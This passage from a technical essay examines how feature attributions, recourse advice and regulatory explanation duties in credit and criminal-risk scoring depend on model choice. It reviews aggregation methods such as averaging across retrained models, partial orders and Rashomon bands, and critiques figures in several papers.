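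The National Fair Housing Alliance was the first to challenge the change in court. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a second lawsuit, by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers, on October 29. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that the ECOA itself prohibits disparate impact, and the new rule does not settle whether it does.

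Disparate impact also remains unlawful under other laws. NCLC, a consumer group that opposes the rule and represents plaintiffs in the second lawsuit, explains in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that borrowers can still bring such claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court upheld these claims in 2015. For other loans, borrowers may be able to use state laws, and NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong ones. In January 2026, the federal housing department proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation. According to Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, repeal would not end protection under the Fair Housing Act but could make it harder to enforce.

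Regulation B still prohibits disparate treatment. This includes the use of proxies, but only those "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on a protected characteristic. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* therefore advises lenders to focus their ECOA programs on disparate treatment and proxies, without abandoning disparate-impact analysis.

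This shift could make attributions more attractive to auditors, because the regulation now gives more weight to which features a model uses than to how its decisions affect different groups. But a claim about proxies now also depends on intent, and an attribution describes only the model. It may show that a score depends on "relationship", but not whether someone included that feature to disadvantage women. Emails, design documents and the reasons staff gave for keeping the feature would be better evidence of intent.

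Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to disclose known and foreseeable circumstances that may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. Caraker and colleagues argue that this covers the unreliability of SHAP-based proxy audits when features are correlated. This is their own interpretation. The duty concerns risks from the system, and an unstable feature ranking is mainly a weakness of the audit.

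### What attributions can add to an audit

Attributions are more useful for tracing a disparity that an outcome test has already found. Because they add up to the score minus a constant, the difference between two groups' average scores is the sum of the differences between their average attributions:

$$\bar f_{\text{men}}-\bar f_{\text{women}}=\sum_i\left(\bar\phi_{i,\text{men}}-\bar\phi_{i,\text{women}}\right)$$

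Here $\bar f$ is a group's average score and $\bar\phi_i$ is its average attribution for feature $i$. If the analyst explains the yes-or-no decision instead of the score, the left side is the difference in approval rates.

In the example where no woman gets a loan, this calculation corrects the misleading ranking. In the linear model, the attribution to income averages zero for both men and women. The attribution to sex is +0.5 for men and −0.5 for women, so sex accounts for the whole 1-point gap in average scores even though it ranks last for every applicant. In the product model, the gap is 0.5, and sex also accounts for all of it. An auditor who compares the groups would reach the same conclusion about both models.

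The two models match here partly because income is independent of sex. When features are correlated, different models can divide the same gap differently among them. Adding up the attributions of closely related features removes much of this variation, because the total stays about the same however a model splits the credit. But an auditor cannot tell from the total how much of the credit went to a proxy and how much to a legitimate feature in the same group.

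Attributions can also show that a model uses a feature it should not. If a lender says its model ignores postcode, a nonzero marginal attribution for postcode contradicts the claim, provided the auditor has ruled out sampling noise. An attribution of zero for one person does not confirm the claim, because it can result from effects that cancel out. To test the claim, the auditor would have to compare applicants who differ only in postcode, as described earlier.

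An auditor of the XGBoost model of the Adult data could first compare how often it predicts high earnings for men and for women across the whole dataset. Comparing the two groups' combined attributions for sex, marital status and relationship would then show how much those features contribute to the difference in the model's scores. The auditor could also retrain the model without the three features and measure the difference in predictions again. If it hardly changes, other features carry the same information, and dropping these three will not solve the problem.

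## Reasons given to individuals and advice on changing a decision

Refused applicants get a notice but do not see an audit. They may want the notice to give both the *reason* for the refusal, meaning what counted against them, and *recourse*, meaning a change they can make that would turn the refusal into an approval. The feature that counted most against an applicant need not be the best one to change, so a lender's single list of top-ranked features may not provide both. The reason can also be the same under two models while the recourse differs.

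### One refusal under two models

Suppose a bank considers only an applicant's income, in thousands of dollars a year, and their debt ratio, the share of income that goes to debt payments. A decision tree approves anyone with an income of at least 50 and a debt ratio of at most 0.4. A linear model approves anyone whose income minus 50 times the debt ratio is at least 30.

An applicant has an income of 45 and a debt ratio of 0.35. The tree rejects the application because the income is below 50. The linear model rejects it because the score is 45 − 17.5 = 27.5, which is 2.5 points short.

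| Change | Tree | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Income rises to 47.5 | refused | approved |
| Debt ratio falls to 0.30 | refused | approved |
| Income rises to 50 | approved | approved |

To change the tree's decision, the applicant has to raise their income to 50, and paying off debt has no effect. Half that increase is enough to change the linear model's decision, and so is a lower debt ratio.

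The attributions do not show this difference. Suppose the applicant is compared with a borrower who has the average income of 55 and the average debt ratio of 0.30. In the linear model, the applicant's income has an attribution of 45 − 55 = −10, and the debt ratio has an attribution of −50 × 0.05 = −2.5. The tree approves the average borrower. It would refuse that borrower if they had the applicant's income, but would still approve them if they had the applicant's debt ratio, so income gets all of the attribution and the debt ratio gets none. Income ranks first in both models, but a lower debt ratio leads to approval in only one of them.

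The ranking is also a poor guide to recourse within the linear model. Income counts four times as much against the applicant as debt does, but cutting the debt ratio to the average is enough to reverse the refusal. An attribution measures how far a feature moves the score from the average, but whether a change reverses the refusal depends on how far the score is from the cut-off. If the bank raised the cut-off from 30 to 31, cutting the debt ratio to the average would no longer be enough, although every attribution of the score would stay the same.

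Which change is easier depends on facts that neither model contains. With a debt ratio of 0.35 and an income of $45,000, the applicant pays $15,750 a year on debt and would have to cut that by $2,250 to reach 0.30. The alternative is a raise, which would have to be $2,500 if the debt ratio stayed at 0.35. Because a raise also lowers the ratio, about $1,820 is enough if the payments stay the same.

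Advice on changing a decision can go wrong when it ignores links between features. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job resets their length of employment, so the lender may refuse them again. Someone who stays in their job and waits for a raise improves both features and may need a smaller raise than advised.

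Thackshanaramana suggests that people judged by a tree model have different recourse from people judged by a linear model, even when both models classify them identically. The loan example shows that this can happen, but Thackshanaramana did not test how often it does. Different attributions are not evidence of different recourse, because recourse depends only on which inputs a model approves and how hard each change is to make. The models $x_1x_2$ and $3x_1+x_2-3.5$, discussed earlier, have different attributions but approve exactly the same inputs, so they offer everyone the same recourse. To find out whether two models offer the same recourse, an analyst has to run both on the inputs that would result from following the advice. Agreement on past applicants is not enough, because the advice may lead to a combination of values that no past applicant had.

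### Choosing the principal reasons

US credit law requires lenders to give the "principal reasons" for a refusal, which are closer to attributions than to recourse. Barocas and colleagues quote two methods from the official interpretation of Regulation B for finding these reasons. Both apply to a model that gives points for each factor, and both pick the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One method uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or just above the minimum for approval.

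In a linear model, the first method gives the same numbers as a marginal attribution with all applicants as the background data. In the loan example, if the averages for all applicants are 55 for income and 0.30 for debt, the applicant falls short by 10 points on income and 2.5 on debt, so income is the main reason.

The second method can give a different answer. Suppose the applicants who just passed have an average income of 44 and an average debt ratio of 0.28, which gives a score of exactly 30. The refused applicant is 1 point ahead of them on income and 3.5 points behind on debt, so debt is the only reason. The lender can therefore name either feature, using a method the regulator suggests, without changing the model. The second method is more informative about recourse, because the differences add up to the 2.5 points the applicant lacks. But it doesn't give the smallest sufficient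 change, because the applicant would pass with a debt ratio of 0.30, and the comparison group's average is 0.28.

Barocas and colleagues argue that reasons justify a decision, while recourse helps the applicant plan. An applicant who hears only about the easiest change may never learn that another feature counted heavily against them. Notices of principal reasons, on the other hand, can be too vague to act on. The official interpretation allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's residence was too short or how much longer it would have to be.

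### A defendant who cannot change the main reason

The example of the COMPAS defendant mentioned earlier, whom both XGBoost and the logistic regression rate as high-risk, concerns reasons more than recourse. Thackshanaramana lists these shares of the SHAP attribution.

| Feature | XGBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | 38% | 29% |
| Age | 24% | 42% |
| Charge degree | 18% | 8% |
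| Juvenile felonies | 11% | not listed |
| Sex | 9% | 16% |
| Race | not listed | 5% |

The defendant cannot choose to become older or undo a conviction, so neither model's main reason gives them a way to change the decision. But a reason can help someone contest it. A defendant who learns that prior convictions counted most has a motive to check the record for errors. One who learns that age counted most might argue that a court should not hold their youth against them. Both arguments are available whichever feature ranks first, because both features have a large share in both models. A notice that gives only one reason would therefore leave out another that the defendant could use.

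Thackshanaramana reports a rank correlation of 0.30 between the two lists, but the percentages do not give that result. Four features appear in both lists, and each is one place higher or lower in one list than in the other. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, so the correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times4}{4\,(16-1)}=0.60.$$

If the two missing features are given a value of zero, the correlation over all six is 0.66. Adding the dataset's seventh feature, with a value of zero in both models, raises it to 0.72. All three results are above Thackshanaramana's threshold of 0.5, so this defendant would not count as a case of disagreement. The code ranks signed values, so minus signs hidden by the percentages could explain the lower figure, but the paper does not mention any.

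The error matters because the paper uses the example to show when a court should withhold an explanation. With the correct correlation, the case looks more like two models that rely on similar features but have different top features. The paper also uses this defendant's two largest shares to describe high-risk defendants in general. It reports a disagreement rate of 39.7% across the COMPAS comparisons.

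### Advice that has to survive a change of model

Recourse takes time, and the lender may be using a different model by the time the applicant returns. Suppose the applicant in the loan example cuts their debt ratio to 0.30 on the linear model's advice. If the lender has switched to the tree, it will refuse them again. Had the lender told them to raise their income to 50, the advice would have worked under both models, but the raise would have been twice as large as the linear model required. Most research on recourse with several plausible models is about this trade-off between advice that is reliable and advice that is easy to follow.

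In an early study, *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022) measured how much the reasons change from one model to another. They trained 1,224 logistic regressions and neural networks on each of three datasets about credit and insurance risk. They kept the best 3% and used Shapley values to explain those models' predictions for 1,000 people. In a second test, they retrained the best configuration 100 times, changing only the random seed.

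Two explanations counted as different if their top three features differed or if any of the three changed direction. Depending on the dataset and settings, this happened in 36% to 84% of comparisons. Among the best 3% of models, the chance that a top-five feature raised a person's risk in one model and lowered it in another was between 20% and 63%. When the models differed only in their seed, that chance was between 1% and 20%. The decisions were much more stable. With a cut-off that accepted half of the applicants, two models disagreed on 4% to 13% of all applicants.

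Brunet and colleagues pointed out that the nearest cut-off can also differ between models, independently of the score and the attributions, which could make a person's recourse invalid. They left measuring this effect to later work. They also did not include tree ensembles, so their results do not show how much switching between a tree and a linear model changes the reasons given.

### Choosing the decision and the advice together

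A lender with several models can combine their predictions by voting. It then needs advice that works for every model on the winning side. Such advice is usually a *counterfactual*, a changed version of the applicant's case that gets the opposite decision.

Jiang, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity*, show that the obvious ways to choose counterfactuals when models disagree work badly. They trained 150 neural networks on each of three datasets, drew sets of 10, 20 or 30 of them, and generated one counterfactual per network. When they kept every counterfactual from the majority, at least one almost always failed under another network in the majority. When they kept only the counterfactuals that the whole majority accepted, up to 70% of people were left with none.

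One alternative method chooses the decision and the advice together. Two models conflict if they make different predictions, and a model and a counterfactual conflict if the counterfactual fails under that model. The method then looks for the largest group of models and counterfactuals with no conflicts. Its stricter version always found a group with at least one model and valid advice.

However, the largest group's prediction may differ from the majority's. Suppose three models refuse an applicant, but the advice from each fails under the other two. Two other models approve the applicant, and each one's counterfactuals are valid under the other. This pair is then the largest group without conflicts, so the applicant gets the loan, although most of the models would refuse it. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the method does not compromise accuracy, which slightly overstates their results.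 Accuracy hardly changed on the COMPAS data, but on one credit dataset with 30 networks it fell from 70.9% under majority voting to 68.2%. Giving preference to the more accurate networks removed that loss.

The method needs only predictions and counterfactuals, so a lender could apply it to a mixture of trees and linear models, but Jiang and colleagues tested it only on neural networks. The guarantee covers only the models in the chosen group, so the advice may fail if the lender later deploys a model from outside the group.

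### One change that every model accepts

Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, a paper from November, looks for a single change that every model on a list would accept. The applicant has a budget, which limits the total distance they can move from their current values. Jabbari measures this distance in standard deviations, so a budget of 2 lets an applicant change one feature by two standard deviations or several features by less. Features that a person cannot change stay fixed. In symbols, the problem is

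$$\min_{x}\ \max_{h\in H}\ \ell\big(h(x),1\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x_0,x)\le\delta,$$

where $x_0$ is the applicant's current case, $x$ the changed case, $H$ the list of models, $c$ the distance and $\delta$ the budget. The loss $\ell$ is larger the further a model is from approving the case, so the formula looks for the affordable change that does best under the least favourable model.

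The algorithm begins with equal weights on all the models and finds the change with the lowest weighted loss. It then increases the weights of the models that are furthest from the desired decision after that change, and searches again. After enough rounds, usually 200 in these experiments, the models whose decisions are hardest to change have the most influence on the advice.

Jabbari also measured how much of the difficulty comes from requiring a single change to work for all the models. The table shows success rates on the German Credit data, with a budget of 2, for people rejected by at least half of the models.

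| What has to succeed | 24 linear models | 12 decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Advice for one model, averaged over the models | 92.5% | 99.5% |
| Separate advice for every model | 64.4% | 94.5% |
| The same advice for every model | 57.2% | 53.4% |
| The advice that the algorithm found | 57.1% | 53.4% |

For the linear models, most of the drop occurs in the second row. About a third of the applicants had at least one model that they could not satisfy within the budget. Nearly every applicant could satisfy each tree separately, but for about 41% of them no single change within the budget satisfied all the trees. This is probably because similar changes improve an applicant's score under linear models with similar weights, while trees can have hard thresholds on different features. The algorithm found nearly all the common changes that existed. Raising the budget to 3 increased its success rate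 for the trees to 90.9%, so reliable advice is possible for many applicants if they make larger changes.

A larger effort budget helped, but the algorithm still failed for some people. With five trees on the COMPAS data, it succeeded for 62.5% of people with a budget of 2 and 78.5% with a budget of 10.

Requiring one change to work for all models can also widen the gaps between groups. On the Give Me Some Credit data, with trees and a budget of 1, applicants under 40 had a lower success rate than older applicants. The gap was 6.7 percentage points when the advice had to work for one model and 29.5 points when it had to work for all of them.

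Jabbari's method allows models from different classes, and some of the experiments combine logistic regressions with neural networks. Success rates were generally lower for these mixed lists than for lists of only linear or only neural models. The main experiments grouped decision trees only with other trees, so they do not measure conflict between a tree and a linear model like the one in the loan example. Jabbari also trained some models on random subsets of the features to make them more diverse, which may produce more conflict than a lender's ordinary retraining would.

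The advice may also fail under a model that is not on the list. On the COMPAS data with a budget of 2, 59.5% of the advice satisfied all 24 linear models on the list, but only 30.5% also satisfied 50 new ones. On Give Me Some Credit, the rate fell from 100% for the listed models to zero when the new ones were included. ElliCE, an older method that looks for advice that works across a whole region of similar linear models, had a rate of 99% on the same new models. A lender that uses Jabbari's method therefore has to include in its list the models it might deploy, including those from other classes.

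### Asking the lender to share the work

All these methods require applicants to do more to protect against a choice that the lender makes. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) object to this in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*. They argue that a lender replacing its model should train several good candidates and deploy the one under which the most earlier advice remains valid.

Suppose that an applicant has followed the advice and that a share $p$ of the good models would now approve them. If the lender draws $k$ models independently, the chance that at least one approves is

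$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With ten models, the chance rises from 50% to 99.9% for an applicant with $p=0.5$, and from 20% to 89% for one with $p=0.2$. For an applicant with $p=0.05$, it rises only to 40%. Ganesh and colleagues consider this pattern desirable, because a loan may harm a borrower whom almost every good model would reject.

The formula considers one applicant at a time, but the lender must choose one model for everybody. If half of the good models approve one applicant and the other half approve another, each applicant has $p=0.5$, but no model approves both. The calculation also assumes that the lender can draw fairly from all the good models, but in practice a training procedure may keep producing similar ones.

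Ganesh and colleagues therefore tested a version that a lender could use. They split each of 39 datasets in half, trained a model on the first half and gave advice to the people it refused. They then trained 100 new models on the second half, kept those with nearly the same error as the best, and picked the one that approved the most people who had followed the advice. They repeated this with three methods for generating advice, four settings for each, and three model designs, for a total of 7,020 runs.

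Choosing among 10 models kept more advice valid than deploying one at random, and choosing among 100 kept even more valid. The gains were largest where about half of the advice would have stayed valid anyway. The choice of model made little difference where almost none of the advice would have stayed valid.

They also found a drawback to advice that is robust by itself. Such advice tends to direct people towards combinations of features that are common among approved applicants, which often reflect how the majority group lives. On most datasets, when advice stayed valid more often, there was a larger gap between groups in *social burden*, which is the share of a group that the model refuses multiplied by the average effort its recourse requires. By choosing the model carefully, the researchers kept more advice valid without increasing that gap.

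Each run compared models of a single class, either logistic regressions or small neural networks, and none used trees. The loan example suggests why a lender might include several classes among its candidates. If the bank has already told people to reduce their debt ratio to 0.30, a linear model will approve those who do, but the tree will still reject anyone whose income is below 50. The experiments do not show how often a change of class would invalidate earlier advice.

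### Notices of refusal in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to a statement of the specific reasons. Regulation B requires the lender to disclose the "actual reasons" and to include every principal one. The 2026 changes to Regulation B, described earlier, concerned discrimination and left this duty in place. Barocas and colleagues note that in practice lenders give no more than four reasons. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) explains that lenders that charge someone a higher price because of a credit report must also disclose the key factors that lowered the person's credit score.

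These rules require reasons for a decision, but not advice on how to change it. In the loan example, a notice that names income would fairly explain the linear model's decision, at least if the lender compares the applicant with all applicants. The lender would not have to add that a lower debt ratio would also have led to approval.

With a complex model, the lender needs software to find the reasons. The FinRegLab study by Blattner and colleagues, described earlier, also tested such software for refusal notices. Besides the companies' tools, it included several open-source ones. The models built by the research team ranged from a logistic regression with just over forty features to a neural network with several hundred. The researchers judged the tools by three criteria:

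- *Fidelity* is how reliably a tool identifies the features related to a model's prediction or decision.
- *Consistency* is how far different tools identify the same features.
- *Usability* is whether the information helps someone with a task, such as helping an applicant improve their chance of approval.

Some tools reliably identified important features even in the complex models, which is some reassurance for a lender that worries whether its notices describe its model correctly. As in the tests for discrimination, no tool was best at everything, so FinRegLab concludes that a lender has to choose one for its particular model and purpose, and interpret the results with the underlying data in mind.

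The consistency test compares explanation tools, so passing it does not remove the disagreement between models. Even if every tool gave the same four reasons for an XGBoost model's refusal, a logistic regression could have refused the same applicant for other reasons. Usability is also a separate criterion from fidelity, because a tool could correctly report that income counted most against the applicant in the loan example and still fail to mention the easier change.

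### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Thackshanaramana attributes the right to an explanation to Article 22, which restricts such decisions and lets people contest them. The EU Court of Justice based that right on Article 15, the right of access, in its February 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

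In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because Dun & Bradstreet had assessed their credit automatically and found it insufficient. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because an ordinary person could not understand the decision from either. The company must give any information it claims is a trade secret to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

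The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is closer to recourse than anything in Regulation B. The applicant in the loan example would learn that a debt ratio of 0.30 would have been enough under the linear model. But the ruling concerns how the past decision would have changed, and it does not guarantee that the company will approve someone who makes the change later.

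Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so many people refused credit by a fully automated system would rely on the GDPR instead. Article 86 matters more where an employee makes the final decision with the help of a score.

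Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones the main requirements for high-risk credit systems to December 2, 2027 at the latest. The postponement covers Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it keeps its original date. But its practical effect before December 2027 is doubtful, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III.

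### Models that the lender did not use

None of these duties requires a lender to explain a model that played no part in the decision. Regulation B requires the actual reasons, the GDPR ruling concerns the procedure that was applied, and Article 86 covers the decision that someone made using the system's output. A bank that used a tree ensemble does not have to tell the applicant that a logistic regression would have refused them for a different reason. If the bank averages the two models' scores, it has used both and has to explain the combined score.

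This limit is reasonable for explaining why the bank refused, but it is a problem for advice on changing the decision, because the lender may be using a different model when the applicant returns. None of the three rules requires the lender to keep its model or honour earlier advice. If the bank in the loan example replaces its linear model with the tree, the applicant who has cut their debt ratio to 0.30 will be refused again, and the notice will correctly give income as the reason.

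## Methods that compare or combine explanations from several models

An auditor or a bank's own analysts may want to know how much the reasons for a refusal depend on the choice of model, even though the bank does not have to explain models it did not use. Researchers have proposed methods for measuring how closely several models' explanations match and for merging the explanations into one.

### Scoring the agreement

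Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score for the explanation of a single case. The analyst takes $k$ models that give the case the same label, computes the rank correlation between the attributions of every pair, and averages the results:

$$R(x)=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho\big(\phi_i(x),\phi_j(x)\big)$$

Here $\phi_i(x)$ is model $i$'s list of attributions for case $x$, and there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs of models. Suppose three models refuse an applicant and rank four features as follows, with 1 for the largest attribution.

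| Feature | XGBoost | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside risk score | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Card balance | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Income | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The rank correlation is 0.8 between the two tree ensembles, 0.2 between XGBoost and the logistic regression, and 0.4 between the forest and the logistic regression. The score is the average of the three, 0.47.

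Thackshanaramana suggests reporting an explanation with confidence if its score is above 0.7, and as tentative, with a warning, if the score is between 0.5 and 0.7. Below 0.5, no single model's explanation should count as definitive. The applicant's explanation falls in the lowest band, but without the logistic regression its score would be 0.8. Keeping all three models and adding a LightGBM model with the same ranking as XGBoost would give a score of 0.57. The analyst's choice of models can therefore put the explanation in any of the three bands, even though the applicant and the bank's own model stay the same.

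The average correlations from Thackshanaramana's main benchmark show the same effect.

| Models compared | Average score |
|---|---|
| XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost | 0.72 |
| The same three and a random forest | 0.66 |
| The same four and a logistic regression | 0.56 |
| XGBoost, random forest, logistic regression | 0.48 |

A score means little without the list of models behind it, and a lender that wanted higher scores could simply add more boosted ensembles.

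The score carries some information. In the test described earlier, a fifth model agreed with the other four 89.2% of the time when their score was above 0.7, and 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5. But Thackshanaramana derived the cut-offs from the same results, and acknowledges that this limits how far the percentages apply to new data. Thackshanaramana also calls 34.1% "barely above chance", which seems too pessimistic if agreement means a correlation of at least 0.5, because two unrelated rankings of 20 features correlate that strongly only 1 to 2% of the time.

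For the COMPAS defendant discussed earlier, Thackshanaramana reports a score of 0.38 from five models and recommends human review. Correcting the error found earlier in one of the ten correlations raises the score only to 0.41, so the recommendation would stand unless other correlations are also wrong.

### Averaging over retrained models

DASH, a method from Caraker and colleagues, merges the explanations of many models of the same class. The simple version trains 25 models, computes each feature's average absolute SHAP value over the test set for each model, and averages these values over the models. This ranks the features for the whole dataset, so it does not explain why one person was refused. A fuller version, published in March 2026, first filters the models by performance and selects a varied subset. Caraker and colleagues also ran its steps on LIME attributions, so the procedure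 does not require SHAP.

The retraining has to produce different models. The short example code in the May 2026 paper changes only XGBoost's random seed and leaves the other settings at their defaults. As explained earlier, that almost certainly trains the same model 25 times, so the ranking would look perfectly stable. The March experiments avoided this problem by giving each tree only 20 to 50% of the features.

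Caraker and colleagues report that the order of two correlated features can reverse up to 50% of the time when they retrain a single model, and less than 1% of the time when they average over at least 25 models. The improvement depends on the average lead of one feature over the other, $\Delta$, and the standard deviation of that lead between training runs, $\sigma$. An average over $M$ models puts the two features in the wrong order with a probability of about $\Phi(-\sqrt{M}\,\Delta/\sigma)$. The paper's formula for the number of models needed, $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ rounded up, corresponds to a 5% chance of the wrong order.

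| Average lead, $\Delta/\sigma$ | Models needed by the formula | Chance of the wrong order with 25 models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 11 | 0.6% |
| 0.25 | 44 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 271 | 31% |

If the two features are equally important on average, averaging more models cannot settle their order. One will come out slightly ahead in any average, and a new set of 25 models will reverse the order half the time. DASH therefore has to report a tie and give up a complete ranking. To find ties, Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference between two features by its standard error, $\sigma/\sqrt M$, and treat the order as unstable if the result's absolute value is below 1.96. They say five models are enough for this test. But with so few models the estimate of $\sigma$ is itself uncertain, and a cut-off of 1.96 would wrongly separate two equally important features about 12% of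 the time, instead of the usual 5%.

Averaging explanations across model classes raises further problems. The first is that the explanations may be in different units. By default, SHAP explains XGBoost's predictions in log-odds and a random forest's in probabilities.

| | Feature A | Feature B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, log-odds | 1.00 | 0.40 | A |
| Random forest, probability | 0.05 | 0.20 | B |
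| Average of the raw values | 0.53 | 0.30 | A |
| Average of each feature's share | 0.46 | 0.54 | B |
| Average rank | 1.5 | 1.5 | tie |

The raw average mostly repeats XGBoost's explanation because its scores are larger. Rescaling each model's scores so that its top feature gets 1 would put B first. It is better to explain the same output, such as the probability, for every model.

The analyst also has to choose the weights. In a plain average of four tree ensembles and one logistic regression, the tree ensembles get 80% of the weight. If the analyst averages within each class first, the tree ensembles get 50%. This choice depends on which models the lender might use, so the analyst cannot make it from the data.

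The test for ties also becomes misleading, because it treats differences between models as noise from retraining. If half the models are trees that clearly rank feature A above feature B, and the other half are linear models that clearly rank B above A, the test may report a tie, just as it would for two interchangeable features. Running the test separately for each model class would distinguish the two cases.

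### Keeping only what every good model shares

XGBoost and the logistic regression differ on whether prior convictions or age counted more against the COMPAS defendant. But in both models, both features counted more than charge degree or sex. A *partial order* keeps the comparisons that hold in every model and leaves the other pairs of features unranked.

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, developed this idea for sets of good models. They set a limit on the error and keep the statement "A matters more than B" only if every model within that limit ranks A above B. They also leave out any feature whose attribution is positive in some of these models and negative in others.

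In their first example, five neural networks learned a simulated outcome in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ have identical roles. For one input, the average attributions were 3.90 for $x_1$ and 4.65 for $x_2$, which wrongly suggests that $x_2$ matters more. One network, with the second-lowest error of the five, ranked $x_1$ higher. The partial order places both features above $x_3$ but does not rank them against each other.

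Requiring every model to agree means that one model in a thousand can remove a comparison, but it avoids the cycles that majority voting can produce. For example, if three models rank the features A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. Laberge and colleagues also argue that a model within the error limit is still a good model, even if it is the only one that disagrees.

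For some model classes, an analyst can check every good model without training them all. Take a linear regression with two standardized features that have a correlation of $\rho$ and best-fitting weights $b_1$ and $b_2$. For a person one unit above average on both features, the difference between the two attributions is $b_1-b_2$ in the best model. Among all linear models whose mean squared error is at most $e$ above the minimum, Laberge and colleagues' general formula implies that it lies in the range

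$$(b_1-b_2)\pm\sqrt{\frac{2e}{1-\rho}}.$$

With weights of 1.1 and 0.9 and a correlation of 0.9, allowing an extra error of 0.001 lets the difference between the two weights range from 0.06 to 0.34, so the first feature always ranks higher. Allowing 0.01 widens the range to −0.25 to 0.65, so the partial order leaves the two features unranked relative to each other. Laberge and colleagues concede that there is no clear rule for choosing how much extra error to allow.

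They applied a similar method to random forests on the Adult income data. They trained 1,000 trees and considered every forest made of at least 798 of them. This minimum kept the error at or below 17%, about three percentage points above the best error. The partial orders contained 54% as many statements as complete rankings from a single model.

One woman in the data earned more than $50,000, although the forests gave her only a 4 to 20% chance of doing so. Gender had an attribution close to zero in every forest. Laberge and colleagues suggest that a company could use this in court to argue that none of its models relies on gender for this woman. That defence would be too strong, because any two of these forests share at least 596 trees and so are not very different models. The result also doesn't cover other model classes, and in Thackshanaramana's study of the same dataset, sex was often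 among the top three features of a logistic regression. Marital status and relationship, which are likely proxies for gender, often appeared in the forests' partial orders.

A statement missing from the partial order can also mislead an auditor. Laberge and colleagues trained models to imitate the COMPAS risk score itself, then compared a 22-year-old Black man with a 54-year-old white man who had a longer record but a lower score. Age had the largest effect in all the models. Race accounted for part of the difference in the best model, but it had the opposite effect in some models with a loss up to 2% higher, so the partial order omits it. Race is missing because good models disagree about its effect, and its absence does not clear the COMPAS score of racial bias.

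The exact calculations cover linear and additive regression, kernel ridge regression (a smooth non-linear method) and random forests. For boosted trees or logistic regression, an analyst would have to train a list of models and check each one. The list can include several classes, and no rescaling is needed because each comparison is within one model. The order of features within a model can still depend on whether the analyst explains log-odds or probabilities.

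### Drawing a band around a feature's effect

Analysts can also combine partial dependence plots, the curves of average output described earlier. In *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) used software that automatically trains many models and normally returns only the best one. They kept every model whose error was within 5% of the best model's and averaged their curves. They computed a band around the average curve by repeatedly resampling the kept models with replacement and recalculating the average.

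They tested the method on 35 regression datasets, with about 20 or fewer models each. On 15 of the 29 datasets with reported coverage, less than 70% of the best model's curve lay inside the band. The clearest conflict was in a dataset on forest fires, where 21 of the 22 models qualified. As temperature rose, the best model's predictions fell slightly, while the qualifying models' average prediction rose.

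However, the band shows the uncertainty of the average effect, not the spread of the models' effects. If a feature raises the prediction by 10 in half of 100 models and lowers it by 10 in the rest, the average effect is 0 and the 95% band runs from about −2 to 2, so it contains none of the models' effects. With only two or three models, the band always stretches from the lowest curve to the highest, because a resample often consists of one model repeated.

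This probably explains part of the results. On the seven datasets listed with two or three qualifying models, the band contained 96 to 100% of the best model's curve. Across datasets, coverage fell as the share of qualifying models rose, with a rank correlation of −0.53. Cavus and colleagues attribute the drop to more diverse explanations, but bands that narrow as the number of models grows would produce the same pattern. An analyst who wants to see how much the models disagree should plot all their curves.

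A follow-up by the same researchers, *Quantifying Model Uncertainty with AutoML and Rashomon Partial Dependence Profiles* (2026), extends the method to yes-or-no predictions and tests it on simulated data with known effects. The averaged curve was closer to the true effect than the best model's curve was, especially when the data were noisy or the interactions complex. The method needs little extra computation because the software has already trained the models.

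### When the average describes no model

Averaging explanations can misrepresent every model included. For the COMPAS defendant, the share for prior convictions is 14 percentage points higher than the share for age in XGBoost, but 13 points lower in the logistic regression. Averaging the two models' shares gives 33.5% for prior convictions and 33% for age, which makes the features appear about equally important.

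Bensmail calls such an average a "ghost explanation" because it may not match any trained model. On one split of the breast tumour data, the average explanation of 1,000 logistic regressions fell in a sparse region between two clusters. Bensmail makes a similar criticism of effect bands, which treat the differences between models as uncertainty around a single curve.

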